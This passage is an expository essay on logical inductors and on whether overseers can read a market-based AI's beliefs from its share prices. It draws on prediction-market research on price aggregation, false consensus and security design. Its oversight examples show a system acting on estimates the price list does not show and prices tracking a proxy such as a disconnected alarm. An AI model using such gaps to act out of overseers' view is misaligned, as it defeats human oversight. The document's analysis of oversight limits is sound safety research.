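# Do Prices on Human-Written Sentences Reveal What a Market-Based AI Believes?

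## Background: how a market can hold beliefs as prices

A logical inductor is a system that holds its beliefs as market prices. Every sentence in some formal language has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price on day n is the probability the system gives the sentence that day, so a price of 75 cents on Goldbach's conjecture means the system gives it a 75% probability. A system with such prices is a logical inductor only if no trading strategy that a computer can work out efficiently can make unlimited profits from them over time while risking only a limited loss.

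*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) states this condition and gives an algorithm that meets it. The paper came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety research organisation in Berkeley, California, but it addresses a much older problem. A person can be unsure what a computer will output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see. They can also be unsure because they know the program and the input but have not had time to work out the result. Looking at the coin resolves the first kind of uncertainty, but only more thinking resolves the second, which is called logical uncertainty.

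Ordinary probability theory does not allow for the second kind. One of its laws is that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Then "1+1=2" implies that it is, because any statement implies a mathematical truth. A reasoner who obeys the law must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2, even without having calculated anything.

The classical defence of the laws of probability rests on betting. Frank Ramsey, in an essay published posthumously in 1931, and Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, argued that people whose degrees of belief break these laws will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses them money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows even one logical fact that a bettor lacks can also make a Dutch book against that bettor, as the philosopher Ellery Eells noted in 1990, so only a reasoner who knew all of logic would be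 safe. Garrabrant and colleagues lowered the standard to one that a computer can meet. Their bookmakers have limited computing time to find winning bets, and the reasoner may lose some money to them, as long as the losses do not grow without limit.

### The parts of the market

The market sets prices on sentences in a formal language, such as that of Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. These sentences can express Goldbach's conjecture, the claim that a certain program outputs 0 on a certain input, or even the claim that the market's own price for another sentence will be above 70 cents on day 40. The traded language consists of all the sentences that the market prices.

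Each day the algorithm writes out a belief state, which is a finite list of sentences and their prices. The whole history is like a spreadsheet with a row for every sentence and a column for every day. The beliefs are explicit because the spreadsheet contains only what the system has already written down, which distinguishes what it believes from what it could work out. Most people, for example, already believe that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but with sixteen ones they have to stop and count before they believe the answer.

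Alongside the market runs a deductive process, the procedure that gradually announces which sentences have been established. Formally it is a growing series of finite sets of sentences, D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ and so on, which a computer can generate. In the standard example, Dₙ holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. One can also picture a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database. When announcements of this kind eventually fix a sentence as true or false, it is a settled sentence, and bets on it have a known payoff. (Some sentences are never settled, and what fixes their prices is a problem of its own.)

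A trader is a program that produces a daily strategy for buying and selling shares. Each strategy is a formula that takes the price history up to and including that day and gives the number of shares to buy in each sentence it mentions, with negative numbers for sales. For example, buying three shares of φ at 40 cents and selling two shares of ψ at 30 cents costs 60 cents net. A very simple trader might compare the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", which is logically the same claim, then buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one, regardless of what φ is about.

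A trader's strategy must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time the trader takes to write its strategy for day n grows at most polynomially in n. The strategy must also be continuous, so that a tiny change in a price causes only a tiny change in the order. Without continuity, the market would break down on sentences about itself, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". At 49 cents the sentence is true and the share is worth a dollar; at 50 cents it is false and the share is worthless. A trader that could switch from buying to selling exactly at 50 cents would trade at every price. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between.

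Before the sentences in a trader's portfolio are settled, the definition gives the portfolio a value in each world that is still possible. A "world" is an assignment of true or false to every sentence. On day n, the remaining worlds are those that respect the meaning of "and", "or" and "not" and make everything in Dₙ true. Every share is worth either a dollar or nothing in each of these worlds, so the portfolio, including cash spent or received, has a definite value there. Suppose a trader has bought one share of φ at 40 cents and one share of "not φ" at 50 cents. In every remaining world, exactly one of these shares is worth a dollar, so the trader is 10 cents up in all of them, though nobody knows which share will pay. A trader that bought only φ, at 40 cents, is 60 cents up in some worlds and 40 cents down in others until the deductive process removes one group or the other.

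Now collect all these values, over all days and over all the worlds in play on each day:

{ W(T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W a world consistent with Dₙ }

Here Tᵢ is the trade made on day i, and W( ) gives the value of the accumulated trades in world W. The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

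A market fails the criterion if it keeps the price of "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever. Suppose a trader buys one share a day. Until the deductive process announces that 1+1=2, the trader's worst case is a loss of 50 cents for each day so far. After the announcement, every share it holds is worth a dollar in every remaining world, and each new purchase adds a riskless 50 cents. The criterion does allow traders to win a limited amount, or to win without limit if they could do so only by risking unlimited losses.

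### How the algorithm finds its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process. They did so by building one from a weighted pool of traders and a market maker that trades against the pool.

The algorithm works through a list of all efficiently computable traders, adding trader k to the pool on day k. Each trader joins as many copies, one for every budget of b dollars (b = 1, 2, 3 and so on), and the algorithm shrinks a copy's orders whenever they could take its losses past b dollars in any world still in play. In the pool's combined order, the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^(−k−b), so traders far down the list and copies with large budgets carry little weight, and all the copies together can never lose more than $2. If any one trader could exploit the market, the pool could too, because some copy of that trader would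 make unlimited gains, the pool would receive a fixed fraction of them, and the other copies could reduce the total by no more than $2.

The market maker receives the pool's strategy for the day before it sets prices. It can therefore calculate how many shares the pool would buy or sell at every possible set of prices, and look for a set that leaves the pool nothing to gain. For example, suppose there is only one sentence, and the pool's demand at a price of p dollars is 2 × (0.6 − p) shares. The pool would buy 0.2 shares at 50 cents and sell 0.2 shares at 70 cents. It would not trade at 60 cents, so the market maker sets that price.

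With many sentences the demands depend on one another, so it is less obvious that suitable prices exist. The proof uses Brouwer's fixed point theorem, by which any continuous map from a cube into itself leaves at least one point fixed. The map here takes each price, adds the number of shares the pool would buy at the current prices, and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the pool either makes no trade in a given sentence, buys it at a full dollar, or sells it for nothing, and none of these can make a profit in any world. The algorithm then searches by brute force for fractions close enough to the fixed point that the pool gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. Its total gain over all days is therefore at most a dollar, so the pool does not exploit the market, and by the argument about the pool, neither does any trader in it.

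The price of a sentence is the point where the weighted orders of all the traders in the pool roughly cancel out, so it need not match any single trader's opinion.

### A distant digit of pi

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example using the digits of pi. Sentence n is the claim that the digit at position Ack(n, n) is a 7, where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows faster than any tower of exponentials of fixed height. The sentence is quick to write down, but computing the digit takes far longer than the market has before it must set a price on day n. The deductive process will eventually settle all of these sentences, some as true and most as false, but it will settle sentence n long after day n.

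Suppose the price of sentence n on day n keeps returning to 5 cents. A trader can buy whenever the price is below 8 cents and wait for the bets to be settled. If sevens turn up at these positions a tenth of the time, the shares pay 10 cents each on average, so the trader gains at least 2 cents a share. To limit its risk, the trader in the proof never holds more than one share's worth of open bets, and buys again only as earlier ones are settled. Its possible losses are therefore limited while its gains can grow without limit, so it exploits the market. The price in a logical inductor therefore cannot keep returning to 5 cents. It cannot keep returning to 15 cents either, because a trader that sells would profit in the same way. The price has to tend to 10 cents.

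The argument assumes that the digits of pi at these positions look random to every strategy open to the traders, which nobody has proved. If an efficient rule could pick out positions where sevens are more common, even by using the market's own prices, some trader would apply it and the prices at those positions would rise. The 10% therefore reflects the limits of what efficient traders can predict, since each digit already either is a 7 or is not. Once the deductive process reaches a digit, the price of that sentence goes to 0 or 1.

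The example also shows how slow this process can be. When the digits are this remote, a trader that must wait for its open bets to settle before buying again may wait an extremely long time between purchases. Until it has traded often enough, nothing forces the price towards 10 cents.

### What the theorems guarantee

The criterion implies many other properties. Most are proved in much the same way, by showing that if the property failed, some trader could make money from the failure.

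The price of every sentence converges to a limit, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high forever. The limiting prices are coherent, meaning that they obey the laws of probability. Theorems are priced at $1, contradictions at $0, and if two claims are mutually exclusive, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices. The market also learns patterns. If an efficient procedure generates a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n tends to $1, however long its proof is. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who, after checking enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims, might come to trust the next one before he can verify it. The market learns logical relations in the same way. If a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the prices of the three possible outputs add up to about $1 long before anyone can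 run the program.

Prices on sentences about the market's own current prices also become accurate, even when the sentences are designed to be hard to price accurately. For a series of sentences of the form "on day n this sentence will have a price below 80 cents", the day-n price converges on 80 cents, and no efficient trader can tell which side of 80 cents it will fall on.

All of these results concern the long run and guarantee little about any given day. One theorem shows that a logical inductor remains a logical inductor if its prices are changed on finitely many days. If somebody set every price to zero on day 23, the market would still satisfy the criterion, because traders could make only a finite profit from one day's bad prices. But a person who consulted the market that day would get nonsense. For a theory as rich as arithmetic, no program can calculate the day by which each theorem's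 price must have come within a given distance of a dollar. Such a program could be used to decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do for a theory that rich.

Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare their algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, an idealised method of prediction that no computer can carry out but that has served as a model for methods computers can. They left it to experiment to show whether a simplified market, with a modest number of fast traders and approximate prices, would do well in some limited domain. Safety arguments that rest on logical inductors are therefore primarily about an idealised design.

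### Looking up a belief

The framework also applies outside mathematics. The basic sentences could be about the pixels in a webcam image, and the deductive process could output what the camera recorded. The market would then learn to predict the camera's feed. One market could price both mathematical sentences and sentences about pixels, so we can reasonably imagine an AI system whose entire picture of the world is a belief state of this sort.

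Beliefs held as prices are of interest for AI safety because overseers might be able to read them directly. Suppose the overseers of an AI system want to know whether it expects a certain pump to fail. If they ask it, they need some reason to think its answer is honest. Getting a model to report what it knows is a research problem called eliciting latent knowledge. With a logical inductor, the overseers can instead find the sentence "the pump will fail this week" in the list and read its price. By construction, that price is the system's credence and the number at which every trader trades, so the overseers don't need the system to describe its beliefs. If this works, it gives them guaranteed access to credences for any sentence in the traded language, without relying on the system's honesty.

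The algorithm limits this access in several ways. On any day, the list of prices is finite and covers only sentences that the pool's strategy for that day involves. Every other sentence has a price of 0 by convention, so an overseer who looks up a sentence too early may read a zero that does not reflect disbelief. The overseer also cannot make the system spend more effort on the pump, because the algorithm works through its traders in a fixed order and has no obvious mechanism for directing effort at a chosen question. Finally, a price comes without reasons. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede that the way their inductor updates its beliefs is "not very transparent".

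A harder difficulty concerns the meaning of the sentences. When the algorithm runs on the output of a theorem prover, it receives only a stream of items such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true" and "number 8517 is false", and it develops accurate prices from that alone. Human readers supply any meaning the sentences have for them. Overseers can write and understand questions in only part of the traded language, the "query language", but the market also prices a great many sentences outside it. This raises the questions of which sentences the overseers will look up and what the prices on those sentences mean.

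## What "the market's belief" can mean

The argument for reading an AI system's beliefs off its prices has two premises:

1. The system's beliefs are its prices.
2. Overseers can read any price.
3. Therefore, overseers can read the system's beliefs.

The conclusion follows only if "read" has the same meaning throughout. Anyone with access to the price list can look up sentence number 19666 and see that its price is 30 cents. But to read a belief, the overseer also has to know what the system is 30% confident of. That requirement causes most of the trouble with the second premise. The problem with the first premise is that several things inside a market-based AI could reasonably count as its belief.

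### Three candidates for the belief

Suppose a market-based system runs a chemical plant, and its overseers want to know whether it believes a certain pump will fail this week.

The obvious candidate for the market's belief is the price of the sentence "the pump will fail this week". Garrabrant and colleagues treat prices as a reasoner's beliefs, and their theorems give some support for doing so. They prove, for example, that in the long run today's price on each sentence in an efficiently generated series comes to match the price the market currently expects to set at a chosen later date. A mature market should therefore not price a pump failure at 20 cents while expecting to price it at 80 cents soon, because traders who foresaw the rise would buy now and push the price up.

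One could also look for the belief in the models inside individual traders. A trader can be any efficient program, so one might simulate the pump, with variables for oil pressure and bearing wear, and turn the result into orders. Another might only count how often pumps failed last year. It would be odd to call either model the whole system's belief, since the two may disagree and each has only a small weight in the pool. Still, the simulation may contain the system's most detailed information about the pump, and only the trader's orders reach the market.

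The remaining candidate is the set of expectations that drive the system's actions. If the system orders a new bearing, its decision presumably depended on some estimate of the chance of failure. These expectations matter most to overseers who are worried about what the system will do.

Nothing in logical induction as published fits this last description, because the algorithm only outputs prices. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it is "not a decision-making algorithm", meaning that it does not decide what to think about. It does not decide what to do either, so anyone using it to run a plant has to add a rule for choosing actions.

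### Why the action rule matters

A natural rule would calculate the expected cost of each action from the market's prices. Suppose a repair costs $10,000, a failure costs $100,000, and the market sets these prices:

| Sentence | Price |
|---|---|
| The system repairs the pump | 95 cents |
| The system repairs the pump and it fails anyway | 1 cent |
| The system does not repair the pump | 5 cents |
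| The system does not repair the pump and it fails | 3 cents |

The rule divides 3 cents by 5 cents to get a 60% chance of failure without a repair. With a repair, the chance is 1/95, or about 1%. The expected cost is therefore $60,000 without the repair and about $11,000 with it, so the system repairs the pump.

An overseer who looks up only "the pump will fail this week" will find a price of about 4 cents, the sum of the prices for the two ways it can fail. At that probability the expected loss is $4,000, and a $10,000 repair looks like a waste of money. The price is low because the market already expects the repair. So even when the rule takes all its probabilities from the market, the overseer has to look up the same sentences the rule uses.

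The 60% may also be unreliable. If the system always repairs pumps like this one, shares in "the system does not repair the pump" and "the system does not repair the pump and it fails" all turn out to be worthless. Both prices then tend to zero, and traders have less and less to gain by correcting the ratio between them. The decision depends on that ratio, which is hardly ever tested, though the overseers can at least see it and question it.

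Now suppose instead that the designers train a separate neural network to make the repair decisions from sensor data and past costs. The market still prices the pump sentences, perhaps very accurately, but the network does not use those prices. The overseers have a good forecast of the pump's future, but they cannot see whatever estimate led the network to order or skip the repair. They can learn from the prices why the system acts as it does only if its action rule uses those prices, and the logical induction criterion does not ensure this.

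Philosophers disagree about whether a belief is a disposition to act or a representation in the mind. Ramsey, who helped devise the betting defence of probability, measured the strength of a belief by how far a person is prepared to act on it. Jerry Fodor held that to believe something is to have an inner sentence that means it and plays the right part in one's thinking. The two views agree for a system that takes all its probabilities from the price list, because the price is both written down and acted on.

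With the separate network, the market price can differ from the estimate that guides the repairs. On Ramsey's view, the system's belief about the pump is whatever its repair decisions reflect, so the first premise is false. Someone who thinks of beliefs as representations could still count the price as a belief, but would have to explain why the network's estimate, which guides the repairs, doesn't count. On either view, the overseers have missed an estimate that the system acts on.

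Prices would still be useful under Ramsey's view, because actions alone reveal beliefs only roughly. At the costs above, the system would order the repair whenever it put the chance of failure above about 11%, so an observer who saw only the repair could not tell whether the system's estimate was 15% or 60%.

### Does a price show what the traders believe?

Economists have had a similar dispute about prediction markets, in which people trade contracts that pay $1 if, say, a candidate wins an election. Manski (2005) showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* that a contract's price, which is often treated as what "the market" believes, can be far from the traders' average belief.

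In his model, each trader has a fixed budget, is too small to move the price, and cares only about expected winnings. Such a trader stakes the whole budget whenever the price differs at all from their belief.

In a simplified market, 100 traders have $1 each. Thirty of them think the event has a 90% chance and seventy think it has a 20% chance. At a price of 30 cents, the thirty optimists spend their $30 on 100 shares that pay $1 each if the event happens. The seventy pessimists spend their $70 on 100 shares, priced at 70 cents, that pay $1 each if it doesn't. The $100 staked is just enough to pay whichever side wins, so the market settles at 30 cents. The average belief, however, is 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%.

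Now suppose the optimists' belief is only 35% and the pessimists' is 5%. Everybody stays on the same side of the price and stakes the same dollar, so the price is still 30 cents. But the average belief is now 14%.

In this model, the price settles at the fraction of the money held by traders whose beliefs are above that price. Manski proved that if the price is π, the average belief can be anywhere between π² and 2π − π². A price of 30 cents is therefore compatible with any average from 9% to 51%, and a price of 50 cents with any average from 25% to 75%. At 95 cents the range is much narrower, from about 90% to just under 100%. Learning from the price doesn't necessarily help, because traders who move their beliefs towards it without crossing it place the same bets as before.

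Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that this is a worst case. Most people would not stake everything they have on a tiny advantage. If traders are cautious in a particular way, which economists call logarithmic utility, each one values a doubling of their wealth equally however rich they are. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys

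y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

shares, where a negative number means a sale. The order is proportional to the gap between the trader's belief and the price, so a trader who is far from the price counts for more than one who is close to it. The orders cancel out exactly at the average belief. In the first example above, the price would be 41 cents. If richer traders tend to hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the price is an average weighted by wealth.

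Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated prices numerically for other attitudes to risk. When the traders' beliefs were spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price was usually within one point of their average belief. The gap grew when beliefs were more spread out, and tended to be largest for prices near $0 or $1.

They also looked at real markets. On the eve of the 2004 US presidential election, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, while polls suggested that 62% of people thought he was more likely than John Kerry to win. An average belief between 54% and 59% fitted both figures, depending on what they assumed about risk and the spread of beliefs. They then compared prices on American football games with about 1.4 million probability estimates from participants in an online forecasting contest, and found that the prices were generally close to the average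 estimate. This evidence is somewhat indirect, because the poll respondents and contest participants were not necessarily the people who set the prices.

How closely the price matches the average belief also depends on the traders' attitude to risk. *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy* (He and Treich, 2012) proves that, if all traders have the same wealth and the same attitude to risk, logarithmic utility is the only kind of risk aversion for which the price equals the average belief whatever the traders believe. In one of its examples, two traders have beliefs of 10% and 90% and another standard form of risk aversion. The market can balance at about 24, 50 or 76 cents, so the traders' beliefs don't even determine the price.

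### When the price is the credence by definition

This may not matter for a logical inductor. *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004), an early response to Manski on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, said that defenders of prediction markets had claimed only that prices predict events well, not that a price is the traders' average belief. The designers of a market-based AI can go further and define its credence as the price. The AI then has no separate credence for the price to misrepresent, whereas human traders have beliefs whether or not there is a market.

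The traders may not even have an average belief to compare the price with. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a trader doesn't need an opinion about whether a sentence is true. The trader that compares φ with "not not φ" has no probability for φ, yet its orders help set the price.

So Manski's result does not refute the first premise if "belief" means the price, but it matters to anyone who hopes to use a price to find out what the traders' models contain. Suppose a pool has two traders, and at a price of p dollars the first buys 3 × (0.9 − p) shares and the second buys 7 × (0.2 − p). Their orders cancel at 41 cents. If the first trader bets ten times as heavily on the same probability estimate, the price rises to about 77 cents, although neither trader has changed its estimate. An overseer who sees only the price cannot tell whether the evidence changed or a trader changed how heavily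 it bets.

Giving larger bets more influence can be useful. Wolfers and Zitzewitz note that a wealth-weighted average of traders' beliefs may predict better than a simple average if accurate traders grow richer over time. The logical induction algorithm also restricts traders that have used up their budgets on bad bets. Prices can still fail to reflect what traders know.

He and Treich's example suggests that more than one set of prices may be suitable on a given day. The proof that the market maker can always find suitable prices guarantees only that at least one set exists, and the algorithm uses the first acceptable set it finds. On some days, the system's credence may therefore depend partly on the order in which the algorithm tries fractions. The long-run theorems hold whichever set it picks, but an overseer who looks up a single price on a single day may see a number that resulted from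 the search order.

### Which prices can overseers use?

The second premise is true in the sense that the algorithm writes down its prices and overseers can look at them. But the traded language is much larger than the query language, and traders can also use concepts that are not sentences at all, such as a quantity calculated halfway through a program. Overseers can learn about one of the system's concepts from a price only if some sentence expresses that concept, someone looks the sentence up, and it means the same to the overseers as it does in the market.

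The simplest gap occurs when nobody looks up a price. Suppose the market gives a 35% probability to "valve 6 will close while the pump is running", which would burst a pipe. The sentence is in plain words and its price is listed, but no overseer has thought to check it. Overseers can't check everything, since even a plant with forty valves, each either open or closed, has more than a trillion possible combinations. They could use a program to search for high-priced sentences containing words like "burst" or "fire", but it would find only the kinds of danger that somebody had thought to describe. This gap is the easiest to narrow, because once somebody thinks of the question, they can usually just look up the answer.

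The market's belief is harder to identify when a concept helps traders predict but no sentence in use expresses it. For example, a trader might combine vibration readings from three bearings with the oil temperature into a single number, then use it to bet successfully on pump failures, motor current and noise complaints. Engineers have no word for what the number measures. A traded language as rich as arithmetic can describe any computation, so it does contain a sentence such as "this program's output on today's readings is above 5". But overseers would have to find the program among all the traders before they could write that sentence. Even then, once the deductive process had run the program, the price would go to 0 or 1, and they would learn only whether the output was above 5, not what the number stood for.

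In the remaining case, overseers look up a sentence in familiar words, but its price tracks something other than what those words mean to them. Suppose the deductive process learns about pump failures from a maintenance log, and technicians log a failure only when an alarm sounds. Traders who bet on "the pump will fail" then make money by predicting alarms. If somebody disconnects the alarm, the price falls towards zero even if the pump is getting worse, and any trader that keeps betting on real failures loses money. Overseers can't tell from the price list that the low price is misleading. The English word "fail" has no effect on the price, because the algorithm handles the sentence only as a numbered item.

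In the vibration example, what the system believes depends on which view of belief is right. Suppose the trader's number measures a kind of bearing wear. The trader's bets move the prices that the action rule uses, so the system slows the motor and orders new parts, much as an engineer would if she knew the bearings were worn. On the dispositional view, the system arguably believes that the bearings are worn, even if no sentence on its price list means that. Somebody who counts only the listed sentences as the system's representations can deny this, and say that an overseer who had read and understood every price would have read every belief. But this defence of the first premise only changes what counts as a belief. The system would still slow the motor because of wear that the overseers didn't know about.

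## When a price carries what the traders know

Suppose the overseers have found the right sentence, and it means the same to them as it does in the market. Its price may still leave out things the traders know, because each trader may hold a piece of the answer that is useless without the others. Whether trading combines these pieces, a question economists have studied, depends partly on which shares the market offers.

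### An election that two people could call

Chen, Ruberry and Vaughan (2012), in *Designing Informative Securities*, describe a market with a single share, which pays $1 if a certain candidate wins the US presidential election. It has two traders. The first is a caucus-goer in Iowa, who knows whether the candidate will win the state's caucus, an early vote in the campaign, but not how the result will affect the election. The other is a political analyst in Washington, who knows whether the election will go the same way as the caucus but not who will win the caucus. There are four possible states of the world:

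| State | Iowa caucus | Election | The caucus-goer knows | The analyst knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ω₁ | Wins | Wins | Iowa is a win | The two results match |
| ω₂ | Loses | Wins | Iowa is a loss | The two results differ |
| ω₃ | Wins | Loses | Iowa is a win | The two results differ |
| ω₄ | Loses | Loses | Iowa is a loss | The two results match |

Both traders start out thinking the four states are equally likely. Suppose the true state is ω₁. The caucus-goer knows Iowa is a win, which leaves ω₁ and ω₃. The candidate is elected in only one of these, so the caucus-goer values the share at 50 cents. The analyst knows the results match, which leaves ω₁ and ω₄, and also values the share at 50 cents. The same happens in the other three states, because every signal leaves one state where the candidate is elected and one where the candidate is not. Neither trader wants to move the price, and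 neither learns anything from seeing that the other leaves it alone. If they shared their information, they would know whether the candidate would be elected.

Now add a share that pays $1 if the candidate wins Iowa. In ω₁, the caucus-goer buys it until its price reaches $1. The analyst, who knows that the Iowa and election results match, sees this and buys the election share until its price also reaches $1. In ω₂, the caucus-goer sells the Iowa share until its price reaches $0. The analyst, who now knows that the results differ, again buys the election share until its price reaches $1. An organiser who cares only about the election can now read the answer from the election share's price, but only because the traders could also bet on Iowa.

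*Informational Substitutes* (2017) calls pieces of information like these complements, because each is worth more alongside the other. Substitutes overlap, like two polls of the same voters. The paper proves that in a prediction market, traders with strong substitutes rush to trade on their information, while traders with strong complements wait as long as possible. *False Consensus, Information Theory, and Prediction Markets* (2022) proves that substitutes also prevent false consensus, in which traders agree on a forecast that their pooled information would change. The traders in the election example are in a false consensus at 50 cents.

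### Correct prices and informative prices

Chen and colleagues distinguish two things that an organiser might want. A market aggregates information if each share's price converges to its expected value given everything the traders collectively know. The shares are informative about an event if an observer can also work out the event's probability from those final prices. For example, a share that pays $1 whatever happens is always priced correctly, but nobody learns anything from its price.

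To state the extra condition exactly, write E_P[X] for the expected payoffs of a set of shares X under a probability distribution P. The shares distinguish an event A if, for any two distributions P and P′ that the traders could hold after pooling their information,

E_P[X] = E_P′[X] implies P(A) = P′(A).

In other words, two different probabilities for the event never go with the same prices.

A price can fail this condition even when the traders get it right. Suppose the election market's only share pays $1 for each of the two contests the candidate wins. In ω₂, the caucus-goer knows that Iowa is a loss, so the share will pay either nothing or $1, and the caucus-goer moves the price to 50 cents. The analyst infers that Iowa is a loss, knows that the results differ, and moves the price to $1. In ω₃, the price goes to $1.50 and then to $1. The final price is correct in both cases, and the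 traders have pooled everything they know, but the candidate is elected in ω₂ and defeated in ω₃. An overseer who looked up only the final price could not tell the two cases apart, although someone who had watched every trade and knew how the caucus-goer reasons could.

### When traders can get stuck

The condition for aggregation is called separability. Ostrovsky (2012), in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders*, defines it for traders whose pooled information would identify the true state. A share X is non-separable if there is a probability distribution P and a number v such that

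E_P[X | trader i's information] = v

for every trader i in every state that P allows, although X pays something other than v in at least one of those states. If no such P and v exist, the share is separable. So a share is non-separable if all the traders can agree on a price that their pooled information would show to be wrong. With the election share, P gives each state a probability of one quarter and v is 50 cents.

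One of Ostrovsky's two models is a market scoring rule, in which traders take turns revising a public forecast and earn money for making it more accurate. If the penalty for an error is its square and the share turns out to be worth $1, a trader who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the penalty from 0.25 to 0.04 and earns 21 cents. Traders may bluff or wait if they expect to profit from it. Ostrovsky proved that the forecast for a separable share still converges to the correct value in every equilibrium, meaning every set of strategies in which no trader can gain by changing only their own. For any non-separable share, there is some starting belief and some equilibrium in which the forecast does not converge to the correct value.

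The proof uses an imaginary outsider who sees all the forecasts and knows every trader's strategy. The outsider's beliefs must eventually settle. If they settled on giving some probability to each of several states in which the share has different values, separability would ensure that some trader could expect to profit by changing the forecast, however late it was. In equilibrium, no trader passes up such a profit forever, so the outsider must end up certain of the share's value.

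A share that pays in only one state, such as one on the candidate winning both contests, is separable. So is a share that pays the sum of numbers attached to the traders' signals.

Feigenbaum, Fortnow and colleagues (2005), in *Computation in a Distributed Information Market*, give a test that is easier to apply. Each of n traders knows one bit, a 0 or a 1, and honestly bids what they think the share is worth. The market announces the average bid, the traders update their beliefs, and they bid again. The share pays $1 or nothing, depending on the bits. Its price is guaranteed to reach the right value from every shared starting belief exactly when there are weights w₁, …, wₙ such that the share pays if and only if

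w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ ≥ 1.

For example, suppose a pump has three bearings, and three traders each know whether a different one is worn. A share on "at least two bearings are worn" passes the test with a weight of one half on each bearing. But a share on "exactly one of the two valves is open" fails. Each valve would need a weight of at least 1, since the share pays when that valve alone is open. The total would then also exceed 1 when both valves were open, although the share doesn't pay in that case.

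To see why weights help, suppose the price gets stuck somewhere between zero and a dollar. Each trader then values the share at that price even after taking their own bit into account. This means each bit is as likely to be 1 when the share pays as when it doesn't, so the weighted total has the same average in both cases. But that is impossible, because the total is at least 1 whenever the share pays and below 1 whenever it doesn't. Feigenbaum and colleagues also show that such a share reaches its correct price within n rounds, and that some need about n/2.

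### How fragile is the deadlock?

The deadlock in the election example depends on an exact symmetry. Ostrovsky notes that under a market scoring rule, traders who don't randomise pool their information from almost any starting belief, even when the share is non-separable. Suppose ω₁ has a starting probability of 28% and the other states have 24% each, so the election share starts at 52 cents. If the analyst knows that the results match, the chance of winning is 28/52, or about 54%. If the results differ, it is exactly 50%. An honest analyst therefore moves the price to 54 or 50 cents, the caucus-goer infers from this whether the results match, and the price goes to $1 or $0.

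This escape works only if the caucus-goer knows the analyst's starting belief precisely enough to interpret a difference of four cents, and nobody else's trades obscure that difference. Feigenbaum and colleagues list imprecise prices and irrational traders among the complications their model leaves out.

Finding out more might also help traders bring the price to the right value. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (Galanis and Mikhalishchev, 2024) studies traders who can buy extra signals before each forecast. If a share pays a different amount in every state, its price converges to the right value once signals are cheap enough, whoever the traders are and whatever they know.

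A share on a sentence, however, pays only $1 or nothing. Their classification implies that if the sentence is true in at least two states and false in at least two, the price can get stuck for some traders and starting beliefs, however little a signal costs, as long as it isn't free. The problem arises when the traders agree on a price near $1 or near zero. At 99 cents, under the squared-error rule, even a signal that revealed whether the sentence is true would earn a trader less than a cent on average. If the signal costs more than that, nobody buys it, and the price stays at 99 cents even in the unlikely state where the sentence is false.

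### Choosing which shares to offer

The obvious remedy is to offer more shares. Chen and colleagues ask how many are needed when the designer does not know how information is spread among the traders. They prove that only complete markets are always informative about every event. A market with a separate share for every possible outcome is complete, and its prices give the probability of each outcome. But such markets quickly become enormous. A US presidential election would need more than 2⁵⁰ shares, one for each way the states could vote.

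One might expect to need far fewer shares if only one event matters. But the number can still be prohibitive. To be sure of being informative about a single event, whatever the traders' signals, a market needs at least

min(number of states where the event happens, number where it doesn't) − 1

shares, none of which duplicates a combination of the others. The plant with forty valves has 2⁴⁰ states. If half of those would make a pump fail, the market would need about 550 billion shares to guarantee an informative price on pump failure alone. This is the cost of a guarantee against the worst possible arrangement of information, and many arrangements would need far fewer.

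A designer who knows which signals each trader might receive can manage with one share, as long as the signals together identify the state. The method is to give every signal its own power of ten and make the share pay the sum. In the election example:

| Signal | Amount |
|---|---|
| The two results match | $1 |
| The two results differ | $10 |
| Iowa is a win | $100 |
| Iowa is a loss | $1,000 |

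The share is then worth $101 in ω₁, $1,010 in ω₂, $110 in ω₃ and $1,001 in ω₄. It is separable because it is a sum of signals, and an observer can read the state from the digits of the final price. Chen and colleagues accept that traders would find such a share strange. Overseers of an AI system would face a greater obstacle, because they would have to know in advance what each trader might have worked out, which is much of what they hoped to learn from the prices.

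As a compromise, the designer can start with a list of natural shares and pick the smallest set that is informative. Chen and colleagues prove that this problem is NP-hard, even if the designer knows the traders' signals and every share pays either $1 or nothing. No known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time. The designer also cannot test the shares one at a time, because two shares that can each get stuck alone may be separable together.

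### A laboratory test

Chen and Kwasnica, in *Security Design and Information Aggregation in Markets*, tested Feigenbaum and colleagues' theory on students at Pennsylvania State University. They ran eleven sessions, each with five traders and eight trading periods. At the start of each period, every trader privately received a clue, either "G" or "B" with equal probability. Each period had up to ten rounds of bidding, and the price in each round was the average bid.

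In five sessions, the students traded a majority share, which paid 150 experimental dollars if at least three of the five clues were "G" and 50 otherwise. In the other six, they traded a parity share, which paid 150 if the number of "G" clues was odd and 50 if it was even. Only the majority share has suitable weights.

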